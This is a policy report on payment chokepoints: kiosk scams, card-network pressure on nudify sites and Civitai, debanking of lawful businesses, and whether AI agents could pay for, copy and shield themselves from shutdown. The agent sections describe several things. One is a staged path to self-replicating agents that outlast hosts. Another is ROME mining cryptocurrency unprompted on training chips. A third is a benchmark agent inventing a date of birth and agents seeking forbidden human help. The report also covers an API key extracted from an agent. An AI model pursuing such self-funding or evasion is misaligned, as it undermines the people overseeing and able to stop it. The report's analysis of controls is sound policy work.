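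Cryptocurrency kiosks take cash and send cryptocurrency to an address the customer chooses. Reported losses through them grew from $246 million in 2024 to $389 million in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). The average loss was about $30,000. With a limit of $1,000 a day, losing that much would take 30 daily visits, which would give relatives or the victim's bank a month to notice. But fraudsters could get around the limit by sending victims to several companies' machines, unless the companies shared records.

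Even a perfect limit on kiosks would not prevent most cryptocurrency-related losses, because kiosks account for only about 3% of the $11.4 billion reported to the FBI. Most victims evidently buy their cryptocurrency in other ways.

Some fraudsters have gone back to collecting valuables in person. In 2025 about 725 Americans reported handing gold to couriers, and they lost $312 million, or around $430,000 each. A fraudster can use AI to persuade someone to buy gold, but still has to find a courier who will risk arrest to pick it up.

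## Can card companies stop the sale of abusive AI services?

Card companies can drive away many of the customers of abusive AI services, and pressure from payment companies has made at least one large site remove much of its most harmful material. This pressure has not ended the trade in "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person, usually a woman, into a fake nude. Like the pharmacies that advertised through spam, the sellers of these tools need paying customers, but they have found ways to take card payments while hiding what they sell from the card networks. Payment companies have also dropped lawful businesses, often without a hearing.

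### What nudify sites earn

*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) found 181 websites that could make nudified images. A customer typically gets one to five free images, then buys credits at $0.10 to $0.50 per image or a subscription for $9.99 to $19.99 a month.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, estimated in July 2025 that the trade might be worth up to $36 million a year. One site claims to have paid $2.6 million in commission to people who sent it customers, at rates of up to 40%. That would imply at least $6.5 million in sales, but the research company Graphika could not verify the claim for its report *Don't Look at This Photograph*.

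Phone apps may earn more. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Together they had earned $117 million. But people had downloaded them 705 million times, which suggests that many users wanted them for other purposes.

Visa and Mastercard would lose almost nothing by refusing a trade of this size. Their difficulty is recognizing it.

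### How sellers disguise card payments

Nudify sites accepted cryptocurrency before the authorities put much pressure on card companies. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) studied 20 sites and found that they accepted both credit cards and cryptocurrencies.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's automated search in March 2026 found the name of the payment processor Square on 39 of 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. The sites did not necessarily have working accounts with these companies. Some may display familiar logos to look trustworthy, and a search for "Square" could also pick up descriptions of square images. The researchers refused to buy anything because the money would have gone to the operators, so they could not identify the banks through test purchases, the method researchers had used with spam.

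They did look closely at the payment pages of 28 of the busier sites, and found several ways to pay:

| How the customer pays | What the card network sees | Who could refuse the payment |
|---|---|---|
| By card, through an ordinary processor | A sale by the site, or by a company that hides what it sells | The processor, its bank or the card network |
| By card, through a cryptocurrency intermediary | A purchase of cryptocurrency | The intermediary |
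| With Stars, the messaging app Telegram's own currency | A purchase in Apple's or Google's app store | Telegram, Apple or Google |
| By transfer to a "dealer" on an app such as Venmo or Revolut | Usually nothing | The payment app, if it spots the dealer |
| In cryptocurrency the customer already owns | Nothing | Nobody, unless an issuer can freeze the coin |

The cryptocurrency intermediary is the most important of these for card companies. The customer sees an ordinary card checkout, but the intermediary sends cryptocurrency to the site. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that some sites used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram to take card payments, either directly or through a company called Luxury Fintech. To stop these sales, intermediaries would have to check both who their customers are and which websites sent them.

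Only one of the 28 sites used dealers, who do much the same job as money mules. It recruited them through a public Google form that promised $1,000 to $5,000 a month for passing on customers' payments. The site had more than a million visitors a month and already accepted 12 cryptocurrencies, so it presumably thought it was losing customers who would not pay in cryptocurrency.

### Shared suppliers

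Nudify sites also share many other suppliers. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, served 104 of the 181 sites. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that 53 of the 85 sites they studied let customers sign in with a Google account. However, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that operators can quickly move to another provider.

Some sellers also run more than one site. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked several brands to the same companies and found that three of four payment pages used the same image and title. A processor that finds an account selling these services should therefore look for others with the same owner.

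Losing a supplier can close a site for good. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual images, shut down after permanently losing what it called a critical service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images without consent a federal crime.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the deepfake sections of three forums other than MrDeepfakes with their sections for other kinds of pornography. Deepfake activity rose on all three relative to what was predicted from the other sections. It looks like users moved there from MrDeepfakes when it closed, but on one forum the rise began before the closure. Better image software or more publicity for deepfakes could also have increased deepfake activity without affecting the other sections.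 MrDeepfakes did not name its supplier, so its closure provides little evidence about card payments.

### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025 the State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about fake sexual images. They asked each company to explain how it found and removed sellers of the images or the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more. They wanted the companies to search for such sellers themselves rather than wait for complaints. The letter had 47 signatories, according to NAAG's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025).

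Two months later, traffic to the leading sites had not fallen. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of them together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its earlier monthly average.

Visits are a poor measure of a payment control, because a site can lose sales while people keep visiting for free images. Neither the companies nor the attorneys general appear to have published how many sellers were cut off since the letter, so there is no good measure of its effect on sales.

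The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later reported a much higher figure of 161 million visits in three months to the ten busiest sites it studied. Its sample included face-swapping and general image-editing sites without adequate safeguards, so the difference does not mean that traffic grew fivefold.

Action against sellers and their apps has gone further. Britain made it a crime to supply nudify tools in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Apple and Google removed apps openly sold for this purpose. The institute found many such apps when it searched in March 2026 and none in June. Meta sued a company behind a network of nudify apps, according to Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*.

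The law limits how American officials can press payment companies to act. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, got Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. A federal appeals court held that he had violated the right to free speech by threatening the companies. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf.

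The attorneys general's letter made requests without explicitly threatening the companies. But Wilson told them to stop or "face potential legal consequences" in *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). He would be in a stronger legal position than Dart was if he threatened to enforce a law against illegal images, but that advantage would shrink if the companies responded by dropping lawful pornography too.

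### Civitai

Civitai, a website where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures, provides the best evidence of how losing card payments affects an AI service. Some of its models reproduced the faces and bodies of real people, and users could combine them with models that made pornography. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a count of almost 35,000 publicly available models that imitate particular people.

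According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told the company in January 2025 to remove all sexually explicit content or lose their services. The company first tried narrower changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned several extreme kinds of content and stopped people from earning money from images of real people.

This did not satisfy the processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users to buy credits or an annual membership before card payments ended that Friday, but the processor left a day early. The same week, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones, because specialist payment companies required this to continue talks.

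Before payment companies got Civitai to impose a complete ban, the site handled many of these requests by displaying a notice. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the site's market for custom work, found that the notice was missing from 41.7% of explicit requests involving real people.

The booter vDOS lost about half its revenue after PayPal acted against it. At Civitai, the number of people buying credits fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, but card payments were not the only thing that changed. Some customers had probably stocked up in May, as the company advised, and others may have left because of the ban on content depicting real people.

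Losing half its sales may not force a service like this to close. Suppose a nudify site takes in $100,000 a month, pays 40% of that in commission and spends $20,000 on computing and other costs, leaving a profit of $40,000. If it loses half its sales, its profit falls to $10,000, but it can stay open and keep giving free images to every new visitor.

Civitai kept its explicit content, but in October 2025 it opened Civitai Green, a separate site without it, where customers could pay by card through Stripe. On the main site, users could no longer spend free credits on explicit images.

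Much of the banned material survived elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. Tensor.Art, a competitor, had restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

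The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find. Anyone who has already downloaded one can run it on a home computer without paying anybody, so payment controls work best against services that run the models for their customers.

### What processors have to check

Most merchants reach the card networks through a payment processor that a bank has approved. The networks require processors to find out who a merchant is, where it is and what it sells, and to check it against a list of previously excluded merchants. Processors must then watch for signs of misconduct, drop merchants that break the law and report the reason.

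In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a payment processor for helping dishonest merchants. In September 2026 it accused the processor Nuvei of handling more than $30 million for Reimage, a tech-support scam, although Nuvei's staff had described the business as "very bad". Customers disputed more than 1% of Reimage's charges in 57 of 60 months, according to allegations reported in Subscription Insider's *Nuvei to Pay $4.85M to Settle FTC Claims Over Merchant Screening*.

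Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million without admitting or denying the allegations, Payments Dive reported. The settlement bars the company from helping merchants avoid fraud monitoring, for example by spreading their sales across several accounts, a practice known as load balancing. Nuvei must also more closely investigate any client with too many disputed charges, the FTC announced.

If Nuvei kept 10% of each sale, a common charge for risky merchants, it earned about $3 million from Reimage, less than it paid to settle. But a processor that saw only a one-in-three chance of such a case would expect to pay about $1.6 million and might still take the business, so the new restrictions may matter more than the payment.

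American law forbids a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The FTC's two commissioners argue in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) that a payment processor should be liable under this rule only if it knew, should have known or deliberately avoided knowing that a merchant was breaking the law. If processors were liable for every fraud, however careful they had been, they would refuse new and unusual businesses.

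Ferguson and Meador would treat a processor as knowing whatever it would have discovered by following the card networks' rules, even if it did not look. Those private rules would therefore help determine what the law expects of processors.

Disputed charges expose merchants that cheat their customers, but they are less likely to expose nudify sites, whose customers usually get what they paid for. The victim is the woman in the picture, who has no payment to dispute and may never learn which site made the image. To identify these sites, processors would have to look at what they sell or act on complaints from victims and police. The FTC has also brought these cases over fraud against paying customers, so it is less clear that it could use the same argument on behalf of someone who bought nothing.

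### Lawful businesses that lost payments

Payment companies have used similar powers against publishers, lenders, pornography and games:

| Case | Who decided | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and several banks | Contract terms against illegal activity | No independent review, though a partner company won a contract case in Iceland |
| Operation Choke Point, 2013–17 | Banks, under pressure from the US Justice Department and bank regulators | Suspected fraud, but with official warnings about whole lines of business | None for dropped customers, though payday lenders sued the regulators |
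| Pornhub, 2020 | Visa and Mastercard | Network rules against illegal content | No public procedure |
| Steam and itch.io, 2025 | The two shops, under pressure from payment companies | Rules against sales that are illegal or could damage a card brand | Developers could complain to the shops, which did not control the rules |

WikiLeaks lost its payment services within weeks of publishing secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had found that it had broken the law. WikiLeaks said this cut its revenue by 95%, and it began accepting bitcoin in 2011. Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local card company to restore service to WikiLeaks' payment partner, but only in 2013.

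In Operation Choke Point, the Justice Department investigated banks and processors that handled payments for fraudulent merchants, much as the FTC later did with Nuvei. But a bank regulator had listed lawful trades such as payday lending and gun sales as high-risk, and a bank could avoid trouble by dropping all customers in those trades, including honest ones. The regulator withdrew the list in 2014, the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017, and the payday lenders settled their lawsuit in 2019. Ferguson and Meador's knowledge requirement partly addresses this problem by giving a careful processor less reason to avoid an entire trade.

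Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub because of videos showing sexual assault, according to the Missoula Current. Pornhub then removed millions of videos uploaded by users whose identity it had not verified. Verified performers who sold their own videos also lost card payments. In 2021 Mastercard introduced more specific rules, which a lawful site can at least try to meet. They require adult sites to verify the age and consent of everyone shown and to resolve complaints within seven business days.

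The video-game case shows how hard it can be to find out who made a decision. In July 2025, after the Australian group Collective Shout campaigned against games depicting rape and incest, Steam removed some adult games and itch.io hid all of its adult games from search. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, said processors and banks had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could harm its brand. Developers therefore could not appeal to anyone who accepted responsibility. 404 Media, whose reporting had helped expose Civitai, published *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, which criticized the pressure on itch.io.

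People who sell lawful sexual services or content lose payment accounts more often. Nearly a quarter of the adult-industry workers and businesses in a trade association's survey reported a ban from Stripe, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. People who had lost an account may have been more likely to respond. The same article criticized Stripe for serving AI platforms that exploited performers' images, so its strict rules against sexual content had not reliably stopped abusive content.

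President Trump signed an order on fair access to banking on 7 August 2025. It told regulators to stop using a bank's reputation as a reason to discourage it from serving lawful customers, and to look for banks that had refused people over politics, religion or lawful business. Under the order, banks are supposed to judge each customer on objective risks. Regulators can penalize banks for past refusals, but the order gives customers no new right to sue and does not directly tell Visa or Mastercard whom to serve.

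### Can private refusals be fast and fair?

The best argument for letting payment companies decide is that courts are slow and nudify sellers can easily avoid them. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize and placed its terms of service under Estonian law. A court in any one of those countries might not be able to stop it, whereas a card network can enforce its contracts wherever it has member banks. A processor can also act within days, before customers make thousands more images.

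Critics reply that the same speed leaves an honest business without due process. It can lose its income before it learns why, and the company that made the decision also judges any complaint. Switching processors may not help if a card network objects, because a business that can take neither Visa nor Mastercard loses most of its card customers.

Under British rules that took effect in April 2026, payment companies must generally give customers 90 days' notice and specific reasons before ending a new contract, with exceptions where they suspect serious crime. That would give a lawful shop time to correct a mistake or find another processor. A seller of nudify tools should not get that long, since supplying them is now a crime in Britain.

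A bill before the US Congress, the Fair Access to Banking Act, would limit when large banks and card networks can refuse customers who obey the law. That would protect sellers of legal pornography and games, but it could also help a seller of "nudify" services based where its business is legal. To refuse that seller, card networks would need to be able to apply the law of the customer's country as well as the seller's.

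In urgent cases, a payment company could suspend an account immediately, tell the owner which rule the account had broken, and hold the money until someone not involved in the original decision reviewed the evidence within a week or two. The rule would also have to be narrow. For Civitai, a rule against nonconsensual sexual images of real people would have covered the abuse without requiring the site to remove explicit pictures of invented adults.

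## Could an AI agent earn enough to keep itself running?

Nobody has yet documented an AI agent that earned enough, without human help, to pay its own running costs for long. In the closest test, which ended in December 2026, three of the most capable models started 15 small businesses with real money, and all 15 made a loss. But agents are improving quickly at freelance work, and an agent with stolen computing power would not need to earn anything.

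An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, websites and accounts. The model behind it runs on expensive computers, which someone has to pay for as long as the agent works. Today a person or company usually pays, and can stop the agent by ending the payments. An agent that paid its own bills could keep running after its owner lost interest, lost control of it or died.

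### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use that name for an agent with four properties. It works without real-time human oversight. It obtains and spends enough resources to do without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between computers, so that no one party can easily shut it down, and it changes its methods when conditions change. Agents would acquire these properties in stages:

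| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor ends the program or cancels the accounts |
| 2 | Hold money and cover its own costs | The hosting company closes its server or account |
| 3 | Start copies of itself elsewhere and pass on its memory and keys | Hosts close copies faster than new ones start, or conditions change and it cannot adapt |
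| 4 | Rewrite its own methods and code to get around bans and new rules | No single company or government acting alone |

An agent reaches level two when it breaks even over some period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + retries

Retries are failed attempts that the agent has to pay for and then repeat.

A level-two agent may have plenty of money and still depend on one hosting company, because its program, its memory and probably the key to its wallet are all on a rented server. If the company shuts the server down, nothing is left running that could pay for another one. The shops that advertised through spam could easily replace their hosting because a person was always there to rent a new server, but the agent has nobody to do that. Hosting is therefore a chokepoint for the agent even though there are many hosts. Anyone who wants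 to stop the agent this way must first find out which host it is on.

For an AI agent, paying for a new server may be easier than opening an account with a cloud company. An agent needs only a key to hold cryptocurrency and does not have to prove its identity. Qu and colleagues list services, such as OpenRouter, that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency. If a cloud company checks its customers' identity, the agent would need a person to open the account or would have to deceive the company. Closing the account stops the agent without touching its money, whereas proposals to register or freeze agents' wallets would target the money instead.

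### One week's accounts

Two figures that Qu and colleagues cite suggest, when put together, that an agent might already break even. The Chinese AI company MiniMax puts the cost of running its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour, or $168 for a full week. A developer reported that an agent had earned about $200 in one week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, which is roughly ten cents a post. That would leave $32, and small changes would wipe it out:

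| What happens that week | Revenue | Costs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $200 | $168 | $32 |
| Retries add 20% to costs | $200 | $202 | −$2 |
| Competing agents cut revenue by a quarter | $150 | $168 | −$18 |
| The blogging platform bans the agent for two days | $143 | $168 | −$25 |
| The platform bans it all week | $0 | $168 | −$168 |

A one-week ban would use up more than five weeks of savings, so an agent with only one source of income is very vulnerable to a ban by the platform that pays it.

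The agent could lose less by pausing during a ban, and it may not need to run all week. If it wrote its 2,000 posts in 20 hours, running the model would cost $20, leaving $180. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could survive by earning money only some of the time, or from only one kind of work.

The revenue figure is very weak evidence. It comes from a LinkedIn post by the person who built the agent and covers a single week, and people are more likely to announce a good week than a bad one. The money came through a platform, so a person probably had to open the account that received it. MiniMax's figure comes from the company selling the model, applies only to certain settings and appears to leave out servers and tools. The post dates from 2025 and M2.5 from 2026, so the two figures almost certainly describe different systems.

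### Paying for copies

At level three, an agent's copies survive as a group if new ones start faster than anyone shuts the old ones down. This depends partly on the agent's income, because copies cost money to start. If each copy earns $32 a week more than it spends and a new one costs $100 to set up, each can afford a new copy about every three weeks. The group will shrink if hosts close more than 32% of the copies a week. If the weekly surplus falls to $16, they only need to close more than 16%, so reducing the agent's income makes the group easier to shrink.

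This calculation is too favorable to the agent. Ten copies writing the same kind of blog post would compete with each other, so they probably would not earn $200 each. If they all relied on the same company for their model, that company could also stop them all at once by cutting off their access, however quickly they had been multiplying.

Developers may not want to make their agents fully independent, because they would lose income and control. Qu and colleagues describe a shared wallet that the developer can take money from, and a system in which each copy of the agent keeps its own wallet but pays the developer a share of any surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do. If they are right, most early self-funding agents will have a human beneficiary whom the police can look for.

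An agent that runs out of money might not stop permanently. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative design project, point out that an agent running on blockchain-based infrastructure stops when its wallet is empty but starts again if anyone sends it money, even decades later. Ordinary cloud companies, by contrast, eventually delete a customer's data if the bills go unpaid.

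Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments could make self-sovereign agents rare, but think they could not prevent them altogether. Making a crime like spam or card fraud rare would be most of what anyone could hope for. But Qu and colleagues argue that a few agents could still do a lot of damage if they were hard to shut down and could copy themselves, as some early computer viruses did.

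### Could an agent live on freelance work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) tests whether agents can do the work that people sell online. It uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83%, a difference of one project.

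To live on this work, an agent would have to earn enough from the jobs it completes to pay for the ones it fails. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the spending limit for three slightly older models. Dividing the limit by the success rate gives the most that each accepted project could have cost:

| Model | Projects accepted | Spending limit per project | Maximum cost per accepted project |
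|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the freelancers' median price was $200 and their average was $632.60. If every attempt had cost the maximum, only Opus 4.8 could have earned enough to pay for its failed attempts, and only if the jobs it completed paid roughly the average or more. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often but had three times the budget. Actual costs were below the maximum because the researchers set the limits high enough for most projects to finish without reaching them.

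An agent could do better by choosing its jobs. In the early results, successes were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as sound effects, logos and report writing. If an agent took only jobs where each attempt cost $50 and half its attempts succeeded, it would spend $100 per accepted project, half the median price. But it would have to identify those jobs in advance, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Clients on a real freelance site would also soon stop hiring an agent if they rejected half its work.

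In this test, researchers gave the agents the job, the files, the software and the computers, and no client paid them. The index also leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients. It therefore measures whether an agent can do a job someone has already found for it, and finding customers may be harder.

### Running a shop

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. The agent has to find suppliers, set prices, and cope with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. Its score is the average of five runs. The test helps show whether an agent can pursue a goal for a long time without losing track, but it doesn't test whether the agent can persuade people to spend real money.

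In 2025, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a real shop, a small one in its office. The agent missed some easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Anthropic reports that Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. In a second phase, the company gave the agent better software, including a system for tracking customers, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin then largely disappeared.

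People did much of the work that made this possible. Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on the shop, had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025. Agents chose the stock and set the prices, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company's staff would help with ordering and restocking for a fee, so the agents paid for at least some of this help. The customers worked in the same offices, so the agents did not have to advertise to strangers.

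Customers can also cause an agent to lose money. Wall Street Journal reporters talked one vending-machine agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The store in that headline is Andon Market, where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. The store was losing money quickly in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, even if the store never makes a profit.

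### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most direct evidence about earning from strangers comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit. In the first results, three models started five businesses each on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for every business. After 77 hours the results were as follows, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*:

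| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. None of the businesses came close to the break-even condition, since they lost money even before counting the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

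Advertising was the main problem for Fable. All 12 sales in the test came through Google ads, but only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable would still have lost about $70, with revenue of about $1,640 and spending of about $1,710, before counting the cost of the model or of serving the extra customers. Half of Fable's total loss came from one business, which sold funeral programmes.

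Three days is too short to judge a new business, since many businesses run by people lose money for months. The agents were also held back by rules against unsolicited messages and a requirement to offer easy refunds, and a dishonest agent would ignore both. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for income might drift into illegal work if that paid better. It would then have the same trouble collecting and keeping the money as other criminals.

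The agents had less help with running the businesses than in earlier tests, but Andon Labs supplied each business with a US bank account, a debit card and card processing through Stripe. Faisal reports that the rules allowed no human help, yet Astra asked for it 21 times and the models sent some tasks to a person. Identity questions caused trouble even though the accounts were already open. Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, while Fable refused to give a false one. An agent without a company behind it would face many more of these questions, first when opening a bank account.

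### Income from cryptocurrency speculators

Some agents have received much more money by attracting speculators. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became famous in 2024 after the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Someone else then created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, which the chatbot promoted, and the coins people had sent to its wallet rose greatly in value. But the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the account and the wallet. Truth Terminal shows that people will give money to an entertaining chatbot, but it doesn't show that an agent can support itself.

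Spore.fun, also launched in 2024, gave its agents more independence. Each has its own wallet and social media account, and tries to pay its costs by launching a cryptocurrency token. Successful agents can produce new ones. The agents run on secure hardware that can keep a wallet's key secret even from the person who started the agent. Hu and Fangting cite a study that found that some of these agents survived and others died out as the market changed. The agents still depended on people to build the platform and buy their tokens.

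Qu and colleagues consider both projects fragile because most agents of this kind have only one way to make money, usually issuing joke tokens. Buyers hope to resell the tokens at a higher price, so they may all leave at once. Each new agent also has to compete for buyers' attention, so issuing tokens is a poor way to support a growing number of copies.

### Computing power without payment

An agent does not have to cover its own costs if somebody else is unknowingly paying for its computers. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes something close to this involving an agent called ROME. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to ROME. The agent had connected to an outside computer and used some of the graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being prompted to do either.

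Mining means doing calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins. It requires no customers or payment company, so an agent could make money from it without the difficulties the 15 businesses had. But the researchers described ROME's mining as a side effect of its training, so it is not evidence that the agent was trying to support itself. Renting graphics chips also usually costs more than the coins are worth, so an agent would usually lose money by mining unless it used chips that someone else paid for.

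Thieves have obtained far more computing power by stealing API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service. In March 2026, outside attackers stole a key from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and used it for three weeks. According to METR (2026), they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free. At MiniMax's $1 an hour, that sum would keep almost 1,200 agents running continuously for three weeks.

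The key was on a researcher's personal server, in an app whose login check had silently failed. The attackers got it by asking an AI agent running there to reveal it. METR's staff took so long to notice the extra use because they often run very large tests themselves and, since they were not paying for the credits, received no bill.

A small software company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026, someone used its stolen API key to run up a bill of more than $82,000 in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). By early March, Google had not agreed to reduce the bill.

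Spending limits would do more than monitoring in cases like these. A limit of $1,000 a day would have cut the METR theft by 96%, to about $21,000, although it might also have interrupted some of METR's own tests. METR had no way to set a limit on that kind of key at the time. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

A stolen key works only until its owner cancels it, so an agent relying on stolen keys would have to keep finding new ones. AI can already help with the search. In May 2026, a second group of attackers used agents heavily to look for weaknesses in METR's systems, and may have wanted access to advanced models. METR found no sign that they got in.

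## Where could an AI agent's money be stopped?

Banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers can refuse or freeze an AI agent's money, but first someone has to notice that the agent is doing harm and work out which account or wallet it uses. An agent that holds its own cryptocurrency can do without a bank, but it still has to buy or steal computing power. Companies that sell computing power are therefore a promising place for controls, though American plans to make them check customers' identities are unfinished.

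### From the customer to the server

Suppose an agent writes a market report for a client, who pays $200 in a dollar stablecoin. The agent keeps the coins in its own wallet and uses some of them to rent a server. To pay a supplier that takes only cards, it sells coins through an exchange, moves the dollars to a bank account and uses a debit card. Several parties along the way could refuse to deal with it:

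| Who could refuse | How concentrated they are | What they can see | What the agent needs to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Many, though a few freelance sites bring them together | The work, but perhaps not that an agent did it | Another customer |
| The wallet or account provider | Many banks, and no provider at all if the agent holds its own key | A bank knows the account holder | A new key takes seconds, but a new bank account takes an identity check |
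| The stablecoin issuer | A handful | Every transfer of the coin, but not the names behind the addresses | Another cryptocurrency that the seller accepts |
| The exchange | A few large ones and many small ones | Its customers' identities and deposits | An exchange with weaker checks, or a person to open an account |
| The card network | Visa and Mastercard dominate | The merchant, with the cardholder's name available from the bank | Sellers that accept something else |
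| The cloud or model provider | Many hosts, but few developers of the strongest models | A host sees how much computing the agent uses, and a model provider sees everything it asks | Another host, within minutes if nobody checks identity |

For an agent paid in cryptocurrency, stablecoin issuers are the most concentrated point where money could be stopped. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues find that agents' automatic web payments overwhelmingly use stablecoins, mostly from a few issuers that can freeze them. But an issuer cannot tell from an address whether its owner is an agent.

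The company running the AI model can best see what an agent is doing, because the agent sends it every request. It can also cut the agent off without help from a bank. Cutting it off works less well if the agent uses a model that anyone can download, since another host can run the same model.

### What agent payment systems record

Visa and Mastercard control agents' purchases with substitute card numbers, known as tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026). The bank that issues a token can limit it to one merchant, cap the amount and set an expiry date, and it checks all three before any money moves. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe use a similar method in their Agentic Commerce Protocol. Mastercard has also launched a service for payments between agents, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports.

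Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record called a mandate, which states what the agent may buy, from whom and until when. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that either the user or a trusted company providing the agent can sign the mandate. If the company signs, investigators would have to ask it who the user was.

An agent paying through Coinbase's x402 protocol doesn't need an account with the seller. The seller's website answers the agent's request with a demand for payment, and the agent returns a signed permission to move a set amount of stablecoin. A company called a facilitator then usually submits the permission to the blockchain. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites x402's own figure of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, or about 29 a second.

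Other agents use their owners' accounts. OpenAI's Dots, which opened to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, can make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, according to Fortune. The account provider knows who owns the account but may not know which purchases the agent made.

| Payment method | Who is on record | What it limits | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute card number | The cardholder, at the bank | Merchant, amount and expiry date | The bank or card network |
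| AP2 | The user, or the company providing the agent | What the agent may buy, from whom and until when | Whoever runs the payment method behind it |
| x402 | A wallet address | Recipient, amount and expiry of each payment | The payer, until the payment settles, or an issuer that freezes the wallet |
| The owner's connected accounts | The account holder | Whatever the account already limits | The owner or the account provider |
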